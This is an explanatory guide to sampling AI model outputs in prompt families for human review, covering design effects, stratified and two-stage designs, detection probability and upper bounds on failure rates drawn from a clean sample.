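# How to sample AI model outputs for human review when they come in prompt families

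## Why outputs from one prompt family cannot be counted as independent

Auditors test a language model (a system that writes text in reply to prompts) by giving it many prompts, having people judge whether each reply breaks some standard, and reporting how often that happens. A bad reply might contain instructions for making a poison or cite a court case that never happened. Models write far more than anyone can read, so reviewers see only a sample, and the auditor has to use it to draw conclusions about the rest. Statisticians have worked on this kind of inference for about a century, mostly to study households, crops and wild animals.

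An *output* is one model response to one prompt. The *archive* is the complete list of outputs the auditor samples from. The *failure rate* is the share of outputs in the archive that reviewers would judge to break the standard if they read them all.

Test prompts usually come in groups, because someone writes a template or a seed question and then varies the names, wording or language. Such a group, together with its outputs, is a *prompt family*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, observes that safety benchmarks are built from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so responses within a family resemble each other.

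Suppose an auditor reads 400 outputs and finds 16 failures, a rate of 4%. If the outputs came from 400 unrelated templates, the auditor has 400 separate pieces of evidence about the model. If they came from 10 templates with 40 outputs each, a single bad template may have produced all 16 failures, and a different set of 10 templates might have produced none, or 50. The 4% estimate is therefore much less reliable in the second case.

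### An archive of 400 families

The running example is an invented archive of 24,000 outputs in 400 families of 60. The auditor can review only 400 outputs. Unknown to the auditor, 960 of the 24,000 outputs (4%) are failures.

One more number describes how the failures bunch together. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between families:

ρ = variance between families / (variance between families + variance within families)

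At ρ = 0, outputs from the same family are no more alike than outputs from different families. At ρ = 1, all outputs in a family are identical, so reviewing one is enough. In the example, ρ = 0.2.

Even that allows failures to cluster considerably. For example, an archive that fits the description could have 69 families with about 14 failures each and 331 families with none. An auditor who picks 40 families at random will get about seven that contain failures, but could easily get four or ten. If the auditor reviews ten outputs from each family, four such families yield about 9 failures (2.3%) and ten yield about 23 (5.8%). Most of the uncertainty comes from which families the auditor happens to pick.

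The value of ρ depends on what reviewers are judging as well as on the families. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter by Kalton, Brick and Lê in a United Nations handbook on household surveys, gives the example of villages. Age and sex have a ρ near zero, because every village has old and young people, men and women. Access to a clinic in the village has a very high ρ, because either everybody there has it or nobody does. Likewise, in an audit that looks for two kinds of failure, each kind will probably have its own ρ.

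### Why the draw must be random

Survey statisticians say an auditor can use 400 outputs to draw conclusions about the other 23,600 because the auditor knows how the 400 were selected.

The *inclusion probability* of an output is the chance, known in advance, that it enters the sample. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov, in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*, define a probability sample as one in which every unit of the population has a positive chance of inclusion. If the auditor draws 400 of the 24,000 outputs at random, each has a 1 in 60 chance of inclusion, and each reviewed output represents 60 in the archive. The chances can be unequal if the auditor knows them, because an output with half the chance can be given twice the weight.

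Random selection also lets the auditor calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over many repeated draws. For a proportion p from n independent reviews, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.98 percentage points for 4% and 400 reviews. Extending the estimate about two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions. In this example, the interval is roughly 2.1% to 5.9%.

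None of this works for outputs that a reviewer picked by eye. If a reviewer skimming the archive is unknowingly twice as likely to pick a failing output as a sound one, the sample will show a failure rate of about 7.7% instead of the true 4%. Picking more outputs this way only narrows the interval around the wrong rate. The usual interval would still contain the true rate with 100 picks (about 2.5% to 12.9%), but not with 400 (5.1% to 10.3%). *Are probability surveys bound to disappear for the production of official statistics?*, an article in a Statistics Canada journal, cites Meng's (2018) demonstration that bias comes to dominate the error of such a sample as it grows.

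Somebody who knew that the factor was two could correct for it with weights, but nobody knows the factor, and it can't be worked out from the picks alone. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, a review also published by Statistics Canada, identifies this missing information as the problem. Probability samples can be lopsided too, but analysts can correct them using the known inclusion probabilities. To correct a hand-picked sample, they need outside information about the population.

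In 1925, a commission of the International Institute of Statistics still accepted purposive selection (choosing groups that together look like the whole) alongside random selection. Yates (1946), in *A Review of Recent Statistical Developments in Sampling and Sampling Surveys*, recounts how agricultural experiments changed statisticians' minds in the following years. Yates writes that to avoid bias, the observer must have no choice in what is selected, and the qualities of the objects must not influence the selection. By then, "at random" no longer meant "haphazard". Reviewers who hunt for failures by instinct can still be very good at finding them, but the failures they find this way don't belong in the numerator of a failure rate.

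### What bunching costs

The standard error of 0.98 points assumed 400 independent reviews. Now let the auditor draw 40 families at random and read 10 outputs, also drawn at random, in each. Every output still has a 1 in 60 chance of inclusion, so the estimate is still right on average. It is much less precise, though, and the *design effect* measures by how much. This is the variance of an estimate under the design the auditor used, divided by the variance that simple random sampling of equal size would have given. For m reviews in each family visited, and families of equal size,

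design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) derives the formula from the variance of a sum. Suppose each output scores 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, and we add up the scores of m outputs from one family. The variance of the total has m terms for the outputs themselves and m(m − 1) terms for the ordered pairs, each pair contributing ρ times the variance of a single score. In units of one score's variance, the total therefore has a variance of m + m(m − 1)ρ, compared with m if the outputs were independent. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of outputs reviewed in a family, so if the auditor reads only one output from a family of 60, m is 1 and the variance does not increase.

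The *effective sample size* is the number of reviews divided by the design effect. *Clustered Sampling Examples* (Junker, 2010), a set of university course notes, gives a limiting case. A survey of ages interviews both partners in each of n married couples, and the partners in every couple are the same age. The second interview in each couple is redundant, so the 2n interviews provide only as much information as n. In the formula, m = 2 and ρ = 1, which gives a design effect of 2 and an effective sample size of n.

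In the running example, m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 400 reviews therefore give as much information as 400/2.8, or about 143, independent reviews. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, which Anglin (2026) explains for texts that share an author in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. Here it grows by a factor of 1.67, from 0.98 to 1.64 points, and the interval widens to roughly 0.8% to 7.2%. That range includes both 2% and 6%, so the auditor cannot tell whether the model fails 2% or 6% of the time. With 10 families and 40 reviews in each, the design effect would be 8.8, and the 400 reviews would give only as much information as about 45 independent ones.

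Two approximations sit inside these figures:

- The formula treats the families visited as a tiny part of all families. When the auditor visits 40 out of 400, a finite-population correction (the gain from sampling a sizeable share of a limited pool without replacement) brings the 2.8 down to about 2.6. The larger figure errs on the safe side.
- It also assumes equal numbers of reviews per family. Kalton and colleagues work through five groups with 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 interviews and ρ = 0.05. Putting the plain average of 20 into the formula gives 1.95. The better figure is 2.25, because the group of 40 does more than its share of the damage.

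Losses of this size occur with language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests, first as if all questions were independent and then with a correction for related ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of several hundred passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in translation, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. These tests score right and wrong answers, which may cluster differently from safety failures, but the results rule out assuming by default that relatedness is harmless.

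Repeatedly sampling one prompt also creates a family. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier model. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four prompts on which a response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a usable rate per prompt of 4 in 328, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. It did report that about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were affected, which reflects intraclass correlation, the tendency of responses to the same prompt to be alike. Dividing by 1,640 and treating the responses as independent trials would therefore overstate the amount of evidence.

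Kalton and colleagues credit the term "design effect" to Leslie Kish, whose textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) dealt with surveys of people. Ecologists ran into the same problem. McGarvey, Burch and Matthews (2016) write in *Precision of systematic and random sampling in clustered populations* that plants and animals cluster because suitable habitat is patchy and individuals gather more densely within it. A prompt family is something like a patch of habitat, but somebody has to decide which prompts belong together, whereas an ecologist can measure the distance between two plots.

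### Clusters and strata

Prompt families can help or hinder an auditor, depending on whether the auditor samples outputs from all of them or only some.

Junker's notes illustrate this with a student who wants the average grade in a dormitory of 100 suites, with four people in each. The student can pick five suites at random and ask everyone in them. The suites are then *clusters*, and because suite-mates have similar grades, their answers partly repeat each other. Or the student can ask two people in every suite, which makes the suites *strata*. Because this sample includes every suite, its sampling error comes only from differences between suite-mates, not from differences between suites.

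Kalton and colleagues give a formula for the second case. If the surveyor samples the same share of every stratum, the design effect is the average variance within strata divided by the overall variance. When every stratum contains many units, that ratio cannot exceed 1, so this kind of stratification does not lose precision and generally gains some. In the running example the ratio is 1 − ρ, or 0.8. One review in each of the 400 families is therefore as precise as 500 independent reviews, while ten reviews in each of 40 families are only as precise as 143.

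| How the auditor spends 400 reviews | Design effect | Worth in independent reviews | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in each of 400 families | 0.8 | 500 | 0.88 |
| 400 from the whole archive, ignoring families | 1 | 400 | 0.98 |
| 10 in each of 40 families | 2.8 | 143 | 1.64 |
| 40 in each of 10 families | 8.8 | 45 | 2.91 |

Yates requires at least two units from each group for a sample to provide a valid estimate of its own error, and the top row's one review per family falls short of that. Covering every family is also impossible when there are more families than reviews. Household surveyors have a different reason to accept clusters, since travel is expensive. Reviewers don't travel, but they may need time to understand each new kind of task.

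The designs that auditors can choose from are mostly variations on four:

- In simple random sampling, the auditor draws outputs from the whole archive so that every set of 400 is equally likely.
- In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the archive into groups and draws a separate random sample from every one of them.
- In two-stage sampling, the auditor draws some families at random and then some outputs within each of those.
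- In systematic sampling, the auditor puts the archive in order and takes every k-th output from a random start.

With 400 reviews, all four designs can give every output in the example the same 1 in 60 chance of selection, but they differ in how often they select two outputs from the same family. The chance of selecting a given pair from one family is about 1 in 3,600 under simple random sampling, about 1 in 390 with ten reviews in each of 40 families, and zero with one review per family. This is why Pfeffermann and Sverchkov say that standard methods for estimating the variance need the joint selection probability of each pair as well as the selection probability of each unit. It also explains why the design effect in the second row of the table is 1 even though outputs within a family are as similar as before. That similarity makes the estimate for the archive less precise only when the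 design selects outputs from the same family together more often than simple random sampling would.

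## Deciding what to estimate and defining the prompt families

When prompt families fail at different rates, an archive's overall failure rate depends on how the families are weighted. Suppose an archive holds a large family of 900 outputs, which fail at 1%, and a small family of 100 outputs, which fail at 30%. The large family has 9 failures and the small one has 30, so 3.9% of all outputs fail. The plain average of the two family rates is 15.5%. If 99% of real users' prompts resemble the large family and the rest resemble the small one, users will see failures about 1.3% of the time.

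All three figures are weighted averages of the same family rates:

target = Σ (weight of family × failure rate of family), with weights that add up to 1

| Target | Weight of large family | Weight of small family | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per output | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.9% |
| Average over families | 0.50 | 0.50 | 15.5% |
| Rate weighted by traffic | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.3% |

Anglin describes the same choice for programs that sort texts into categories. Micro-averaging counts every text equally, which represents the sample better but lets large categories dominate. Macro-averaging counts every category equally.

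If the archive is a log of real use, the rate per output is usually the natural target, because the size of each family reflects how often people make that kind of request. In a test suite, the size of a family may only reflect how many names or languages somebody put through a template. Averaging over families keeps the biggest template from dominating the result, but it makes the result depend on how somebody grouped the prompts. If the auditor splits the small family into ten families of 10 outputs, each still failing at 30%, the average over families rises from 15.5% to 27.4%, while the rate per output stays at 3.9%.

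Weighting by traffic requires a record of what users ask, and it can only adjust the shares of kinds of prompt that the archive contains. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from a published collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on word use, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Kaur argues that a clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones. However, the chatbot collection covers ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

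The sample can have different proportions from the target. An auditor who reads 50 outputs from each family will find, on average, about 0.5 failures in the large one and 15 in the small one. Each review represents 18 outputs in the large family and 2 in the small one, so the estimate is 0.5 × 18 + 15 × 2 = 39 failures in 1,000. The same 100 reviews can also be used to estimate the average failure rate over families, by giving each family's rate equal weight.

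### Prompts, responses and discoveries

The auditor must also decide whether to count prompts or responses. Anthropic counted prompts for Claude 2, so its figures give only rough limits on the rate per response. If each of the four flagged prompts had between one and five bad responses, the total is between 4 and 20, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses.

A count of prompts with at least one bad response also depends on how many responses the tester samples per prompt. A prompt that gets a bad response one time in ten will show at least one in 41% of samples of five responses and in 99.5% of samples of fifty. Testers should therefore compare two models on this measure only if both gave the same number of responses per prompt. Kaur asks evaluators to publish that number and to report failures in the same unit as the total. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models,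 Kaur found an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate, and no information on clustering for any.

Repeated runs can make a small test look large. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measures cultural values in language models by giving 225 short scenarios to twenty models, in most cases 30 times each. That makes 6,750 runs per model, but the models gave nearly the same answer every time, so the study uses the number of scenarios as its sample size. Using the number of runs would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (the square root of 30).

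The same problem arises when an audit reports how many failures it discovered. Li (2026), in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, looked for changes of wording that make models fail simple reasoning tasks. In one experiment, an automatic check flagged 26 wrong answers among 192 responses. The 26 answers came from only 13 combinations of task and wording, which Li calls prompt keys. Review confirmed 12 keys, covering 24 responses, and removed one where the check had misread the format of a yes/no answer. Li treats the 12 keys as the discoveries.

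The 24 would still be the right kind of numerator for a rate per response, but half of the 192 prompts came from a sampler that favoured wording that had already produced wrong answers. The other 96 were drawn uniformly at random, and 11 of their responses (11.5%) were confirmed errors. The 12 keys are not 12 unrelated weaknesses either, because the experiment used only 18 tasks and two keys can share a task.

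### The archive or the model

An auditor who reads all 24,000 outputs in the running example knows that the archive's failure rate is 4%, with no sampling error. The auditor still doesn't know exactly how often the model will fail in future, because it may respond differently to the same prompts and people will write new ones.

New prompts add more uncertainty than new responses to the same prompts. If an unchanged model answered the same 24,000 prompts again, generating each response independently, the number of failures would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of at most about 30, or 0.13 percentage points. Now suppose the 400 families are a random sample of those the test writers could have produced. With 60 outputs per family and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.2 = 12.8, so the whole archive gives as much information as 1,875 independent outputs. The standard error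 is then 0.45 points, and even reviewing every output gives a range of about 3.1% to 4.9% for the failure rate in new families of the same kind. This range is probably too narrow, because in practice nobody draws templates at random.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. As the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. NIST plots separate estimates for each in its own summary.

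In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) estimate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions, which they treat as a finite population. They use earlier models' results to decide which questions to put to a new one. On two collections of tests, their method gave intervals as narrow as those from uniform sampling, with as few as one-fifth of the queries. The intervals apply to accuracy on those collections, not on questions that might be written later.

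Anglin suggests asking whether the available texts are all the texts that matter or only a sample of them. A company has the full population if it wants to know how many of last month's replies broke its rules, but only a sample if it is deciding whether to release a model. It can use the finite-population correction for families only in the first case.

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Some testers set it to zero to remove the randomness, but this doesn't fully work. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model at temperature 0 gave 80 different responses to 1,000 identical requests. Lowering the temperature can also change the quantity being estimated. In an example Didenko and colleagues take from Miller, lowering it from 1 to 0 changes the expected score on a true/false question from 2/3 to 3/4.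 So an auditor who wants to know what users will see should generate outputs at the setting users get.

### Ways to form families

A prompt family should group outputs that are likely to fail for the same reason. When estimating the rate per output in a fixed archive, the auditor can draw any groups at random and still calculate a valid margin of error, though a poor grouping may make it wide. Didenko and colleagues cite work by the economist Alberto Abadie and others for the underlying principle that how to treat clusters depends on how the sample was drawn, not on correlation alone. A poor grouping is more dangerous for a claim about new prompts. If twenty paraphrases of one template are labeled as twenty families, the auditor will count one piece of evidence twenty times.

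*Templates* give the clearest labels, because the program that fills them in can record which one it used. But two templates by the same writer may be near copies of each other. One template can also cover very different requests, if the blank is filled with the name of a household object in one prompt and a nerve agent in the next.

A *seed question* is an example from which a person or a model writes variants. Didenko and colleagues generated candidate scenarios with a language model, then used the 91 that experts accepted as seeds for the rest. Scenarios from one seed may share a plot or phrasing even when they have different topic labels. If the seed question was in the tested model's training data, the model may also handle all the variants unusually well. The auditor can detect these patterns only if somebody kept the seed's identifier.

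Grouping by *source document* suits tests with many questions about one passage, such as DROP. It fails when the archive contains several copies of a document under different names, or when one long document covers unrelated subjects.

In logs of real use, the natural families are conversations and users. Later turns in a conversation depend on earlier ones, so treating turns as separate evidence is risky. The risk is greatest with testers who adapt their attacks. Under Kaur's rule, a hundred probes count as one trial if an expert chose each one based on the last reply. Grouping by user captures habits that persist across conversations, but a person with three accounts becomes three families, and a heavy user who asks about many topics becomes one very mixed family.

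If there is no record of where the prompts came from, the auditor can group them into *embedding clusters*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists, and a clustering algorithm groups prompts whose lists are close together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) combines such clusters with a statistical model of related prompts. But prompts with similar wording may not lead to similar failures. The algorithm may also group prompts by language or length, and many algorithms return clusters even when the prompts have no real groups.

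Many clustering algorithms also start from random positions, so the auditor should run them several times with the same settings. The auditor can then take all pairs of prompts that share a cluster in one run and count how many still share one in the next. A cluster of 60 has 1,770 pairs, and if it splits into two halves, only 870 of them (49%) stay together. Low agreement means the labels are partly due to chance, but high agreement shows only that the algorithm is consistent, since it could group prompts by length every time.

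The auditor should cluster prompts, not responses. Refusals tend to read alike, so clustering responses could put all the refusals in one family and the harmful answers in another, and family membership would then depend on the outcome. This can also happen when someone adjusts the families after seeing the reviews, and such adjustments can change the average over families a great deal, as the split from 15.5% to 27.4% showed. The auditor must therefore fix the families before anybody judges the outputs.

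### Nested families, overlaps and duplicates

Most archives group responses by prompt, prompts by template, and templates by topic. The auditor should store every level and calculate the margin of error at the level of the first random draw. If the claim is about new templates, however, prompts from the same template must be treated as one cluster, even if the auditor sampled prompts one by one. Very broad groups can leave too few clusters to estimate the error well. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that common methods for estimating the error of clustered data need about 50 clusters, and an archive with seven topics falls far short of that.

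A prompt can also have several kinds of label. Each GYROval scenario combines one of seven themes, one of four roles for the model and one of eight values, giving 224 combinations, so a scenario has no single obvious family. An auditor can use one kind of label to draw the sample and the others to break down the results.

If an output fits two families and is listed under both, it has two chances of selection. The simplest fix is a written rule that assigns it to one family, such as the one whose template supplied most of its text. If many outputs fit the same two families, merging the families is cleaner.

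The auditor should delete a duplicate row if the system logged one response twice, but keep both rows if the model gave the same reply to two separate requests, because both are real outputs. The GYROval file has 225 rows for its 224 combinations because somebody joined two tables without removing a repeated item. Didenko and colleagues calculated their results with and without the extra row. They also found each of the two main category names spelled in two ways, so a program that grouped rows by exact spelling would have produced four categories instead of two.

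### Building the archive list

A random draw can include only the outputs on the list. Logs may omit responses blocked by a safety filter, requests that timed out, and answers or conversations that users regenerated or deleted, respectively. Suppose a filter removed 1,000 outputs from the running example before logging, and half of them were failures. The failure rate over everything the model produced would be 1,460 in 25,000, or 5.8%, compared with 4% in the archive. Leaving out the blocked outputs is correct if the target is what users saw rather than everything the model wrote.

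Li stores the task, its family, the choices of wording, the full prompt, the raw response and the result of the automatic check for every query. An audit of model outputs also needs:

- a permanent identifier for each output, and family labels at every level
- the exact model version, temperature and any hidden instructions from the developer
- the time and position of each output in the order of generation.

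Model versions are easy to neglect. The records of Li's earlier runs include the models' names but not their exact revisions, so nobody can be sure that a rerun would use the same models.

The order of generation matters because the process that produced the outputs may have changed. A developer may have updated the model halfway through. An adaptive sampler like the one Li tested raises the chance of wording that has already caused errors, so later prompts differ from earlier ones. A program that cycles through its templates creates a repeating pattern, which can make a sample of every k-th output unrepresentative. Sorting the file by topic loses the original order unless a column records each output's position.

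### Decisions to record before the draw

Kaur recommends that evaluators register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance. For the running example, the auditor could write down the following:

- The target is the share of failures among the 24,000 outputs, each with equal weight. The result will make no claim about new prompts or later versions of the model.
- A failure is an output that breaks the written standard. The plan names who settles disagreements and how to count outputs that reviewers cannot judge.
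- A family is a template. Paraphrases belong to the template they came from, and an output that fits two templates goes to the one that supplied most of its text.
- The archive is a dated copy of the file, with the known omissions listed, repeated log entries removed and the order of generation preserved.
- The auditor will review 400 outputs. The plan gives the sampling method and the random seed, the number that lets somebody else reproduce the draw.
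- If the auditor changes a family or a weight after reviewing starts, the report will give the result under the original plan as well.

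## Setting targets for coverage and for finding rare failures

"Good coverage" can mean any of four things, and a sample can achieve one without the others. In the running example, suppose the auditor reads one output from each of the 400 families and finds no failures. The sample includes every family, and it would very probably have caught a fault that made four of them fail half the time. But the auditor still knows almost nothing about any single family, because even a family that fails 90% of the time has a 10% chance of producing a good output on a single draw.

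The four targets are:

- *Family coverage* is the share of families from which the auditor reviews at least one output.
- *Detection probability* is the chance that the sample contains at least one failure of a stated kind and frequency.
- *Coverage of failure kinds* is the share of all failures that belong to a kind reviewers have already seen.
- *Precision within each family* is how closely the auditor can pin down the failure rate of every single family.

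Statisticians also use "interval coverage" to mean how often a confidence interval contains the true value over repeated samples. Interval coverage is a property of the method for calculating the interval, so a sample can do well on all four targets above even if the auditor calculates the interval badly.

### How many families the sample touches

In a two-stage sample the auditor fixes family coverage in advance, since drawing 40 of 400 families gives 10%. In a simple random sample it depends on luck. Each of a family's 60 outputs has a 59 in 60 chance of staying out of a sample of 400, and the sample misses the family only if all 60 stay out:

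chance of missing a family ≈ (1 − 400/24,000)^60 ≈ 0.364

The sample will therefore cover about 254 of the 400 families (63.6%) on average. Reviewing one output per family would cover all 400 with the same number of reviews.

Simple random sampling takes many reviews to reach the last few families. The auditor needs about 1,170 reviews to expect to cover 95% of families, and about 3,300 to have a 95% chance of including every family.

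When families differ in size, a simple random sample is most likely to miss the small ones. At the same 1 in 60 rate, it misses a family of 10 outputs 85% of the time and almost never misses a family of 600. If rare or exotic prompts are in small families, the auditor will know least about those prompts.

Family coverage also depends on how the families are defined. If someone merges the 400 templates into 40 equal topics, the same 400 random reviews will include outputs from nearly every topic, even though the auditor has read no more outputs. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the auditor defines the families alongside it.

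### The chance of catching a failure

To calculate a detection probability, the auditor has to specify what they want to catch. Suppose a fault makes half the outputs fail in 4 of the 400 families, so 120 of the 24,000 outputs (0.5%) are failures.

With one review per family, the auditor reads one output from each of the four bad families. Each of these outputs has a 50% chance of being a failure, so the auditor sees no failures with probability 0.5^4 and finds at least one with probability of about 94%.

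With a simple random sample, the auditor misses the fault only if the sample includes none of the 120 failing outputs. The chance of that is about (59/60)^120, or 13%, so the auditor has about an 87% chance of finding the fault.

A two-stage sample must first draw a bad family and then hit a failure inside it. If the auditor draws 40 families, the chance of leaving out all four bad ones is

(360 × 359 × 358 × 357) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.655

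With 40 families of ten reviews each, the auditor has a 34% chance of finding a failure. Ten outputs from a bad family almost always include a failure, so nearly all of the risk of missing one comes from drawing no bad families. Reading all 60 outputs in each of the 40 families would take 2,400 reviews and leave the chance at 34%. With 100 families of four reviews each, the auditor draws no bad families 31% of the time, and four outputs from a bad family are all good about 6% of the time. Allowing for both, the chance of finding a failure is 66%.

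The last column of the table shows what happens if the same 120 failures lie in 120 different families, one in each.

| How the auditor spends 400 reviews | Families touched | Detection, failures in 4 families | Detection, failures in 120 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in each of 400 families | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| 400 from the whole archive | 64% | 87% | 87% |
| 4 in each of 100 families | 25% | 66% | 87% |
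| 10 in each of 40 families | 10% | 34% | 87% |

The choice of sampling design matters a great deal when failures are concentrated in a few families, but hardly at all when they are scattered. Auditors rarely know beforehand which kind they have. Simple random sampling has the same chance of finding a failure either way, because that chance depends only on how many failures the archive contains. Reviewing one output per family does at least as well in both cases.

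### How veterinarians look for clustered infection

Veterinarians have planned for this problem for decades. A country that wants to export livestock may have to show that its herds are free of a disease, and infection tends to cluster in a few herds. Cameron and Baldock published the standard two-stage calculation in 1998. Kopacka's *FFD*, a guide to a software package from Austria's food safety agency, explains the calculation.

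Testing a sample of a population can't prove that a disease is absent, so surveyors choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection the survey must be able to detect. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, a European report on sheep and goat disease, explains that a survey with a design prevalence of 10% has more than a 95% chance of finding a case if at least 10% of the population is infected. If the survey finds no cases, up to 10% could still be infected.

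For a single herd, the calculation adds up every way in which the survey could come out clean:

chance of no positive test = Σ (chance that the sample holds y infected animals) × (1 − sensitivity)^y

Sensitivity is the share of infected animals that the test detects. Cameron and Baldock then apply the formula again to herds instead of animals. A herd's "test" is the sample of animals taken from it, and the sensitivity of that test is the chance that the sample detects an infected herd.

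In Kopacka's example, a surveyor wants to detect an infection present in 0.2% of 15,000 herds and in 20% of the animals in each infected herd. The test recognises 90% of infected animals. Testing seven animals is enough for a 70% chance of detecting infection in a large infected herd. Using that 70% as the sensitivity in the formula gives a sample of 2,036 herds for 95% confidence. The number of animals needed per herd hardly depends on herd size. Six are enough for herds of 7 to 31, and seven for herds of 32 to 300.

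An auditor can treat each family as a herd and each output as an animal. Sensitivity is then the share of failures that reviewers recognise, and people tend to forget to account for it. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, reviewing one output per family has an 87% chance (1 − 0.6^4) of finding at least one failure in the four bad families, compared with 94% if they notice every failure. The software assumes there are no false alarms because someone will retest every positive animal. An audit can meet that condition by having a second reviewer confirm each failure.

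The veterinary designs themselves are less suitable for copying. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* describes a survey with a 95% chance of detecting infection when 5% of herds are infected and 30% of the animals in each infected herd have the virus. It tests nine animals in each of 62 herds, or 558 in total. If failures were equally common and switching families took no extra work, a reviewer could get the same chance by checking one output from each of 199 families. A vet who has driven to a farm may as well test nine animals, but an auditor needs to know how much extra work a new family takes before choosing to review several outputs from each.

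de Blas, Muniesa and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Sample Size Calculations Used in Aquaculture by Simulation Techniques*, tested what clustering does to detection. They simulated ponds of 100 to 10,000 trout in which 2%, 5% or 10% of the fish were infected, either scattered at random or packed into one, three or five clusters. They then counted how many fish they had to catch to find an infected one in 95% of attempts, and compared the count with a common formula:

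n = (1 − α^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Here N is the number of fish, d is the number infected, and α is the accepted chance of missing all the infected fish. With simple random sampling, the formula was accurate to within 2% on average, whether or not there was clustering. For the 120 failures in the running example, it gives a sample size of about 590 random reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

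de Blas and colleagues also tried catching the fish nearest to each point of a regular grid. When infection was clustered, this took 37% to 160% more fish than the formula predicted, and they advise against it if clusters are likely. The result doesn't carry over directly to taking every k-th output from a list. In a tight cluster many fish compete to be nearest to the same grid point, so each has a smaller chance of selection than a fish swimming alone, whereas every output on a list has the same chance.

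### What a sample without failures proves

If the auditor reviews 400 outputs drawn at random from the whole archive and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If outputs fail independently at rate p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^400, which drops to 5% at p = 0.75%. At a higher rate, the sample would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.75% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews approximates this bound, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Kaur traces this *rule of three* to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

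The 0.75% bound also holds if reviewers check one output from each of the 400 families and find no failures, however strongly failures cluster within families. It doesn't hold if they check ten outputs from each of 40 families, because outputs from the same family provide partly redundant evidence.

A common repair is to replace 400 with the effective sample size of 143, which gives a bound of 2.1%. Kaur advises against this because the design effect corrects a variance, and the chance of seeing no failures at all is a different quantity. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model instead. This model gives each family its own failure rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. With an average rate of p and ρ = 0.2, the chance that ten outputs from one family are all good is

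[4(1 − p)/4] × [(4(1 − p) + 1)/5] × … × [(4(1 − p) + 9)/13] ≈ 1 − 5.4p

The 4 is (1 − ρ)/ρ. For ten independent outputs, the chance of no failures would be about 1 − 10p, so in a search for any failure at all, ten outputs from one family are equivalent to about 5.4 independent ones. Forty families are equivalent to about 215, which gives a bound of 3/215, or 1.4%.

By contrast, the same ten outputs are worth only 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent outputs for estimating the failure rate. The number is lower because a bad family may yield five failures instead of one. The extra four change the estimated rate a lot, which raises its variance, but they don't affect whether the sample contains any failures, because the first failure already determines that.

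The beta distribution is an assumption. The archive described earlier, in which some families fail at about the same rate and the rest never fail, has the same ρ but gives a bound of 1.7%.

| Assumption about 40 clean families of ten | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Outputs are independent (ρ = 0) | 0.75% |
| ρ = 0.2, family rates follow a beta distribution | 1.4% |
| ρ = 0.2, some families share one failure rate and the rest never fail | 1.7% |
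| ρ = 0.2, effective sample size put into the binomial formula | 2.1% |
| Every family fails completely or not at all (ρ = 1) | 7.2% |

A clean sample also contains no information about ρ, since there are no failures to compare within and between families. The auditor has to take ρ from an earlier audit or from a similar kind of failure. Without either, the last row is the safe choice, because no pattern of clustering can raise the bound further.

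### How many reviews a rare failure takes

The same arithmetic gives the sample size in advance. Kaur calculates that a 520-prompt test will find no failures 59.4% of the time if the model's failure rate is 0.1%, and calls this false certification. The table below gives Kaur's sample sizes for keeping the probability of false certification under 5%, and the sizes needed for a test with no failures to shift belief by a stated factor.

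| What a clean result should achieve | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds that the model is safe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
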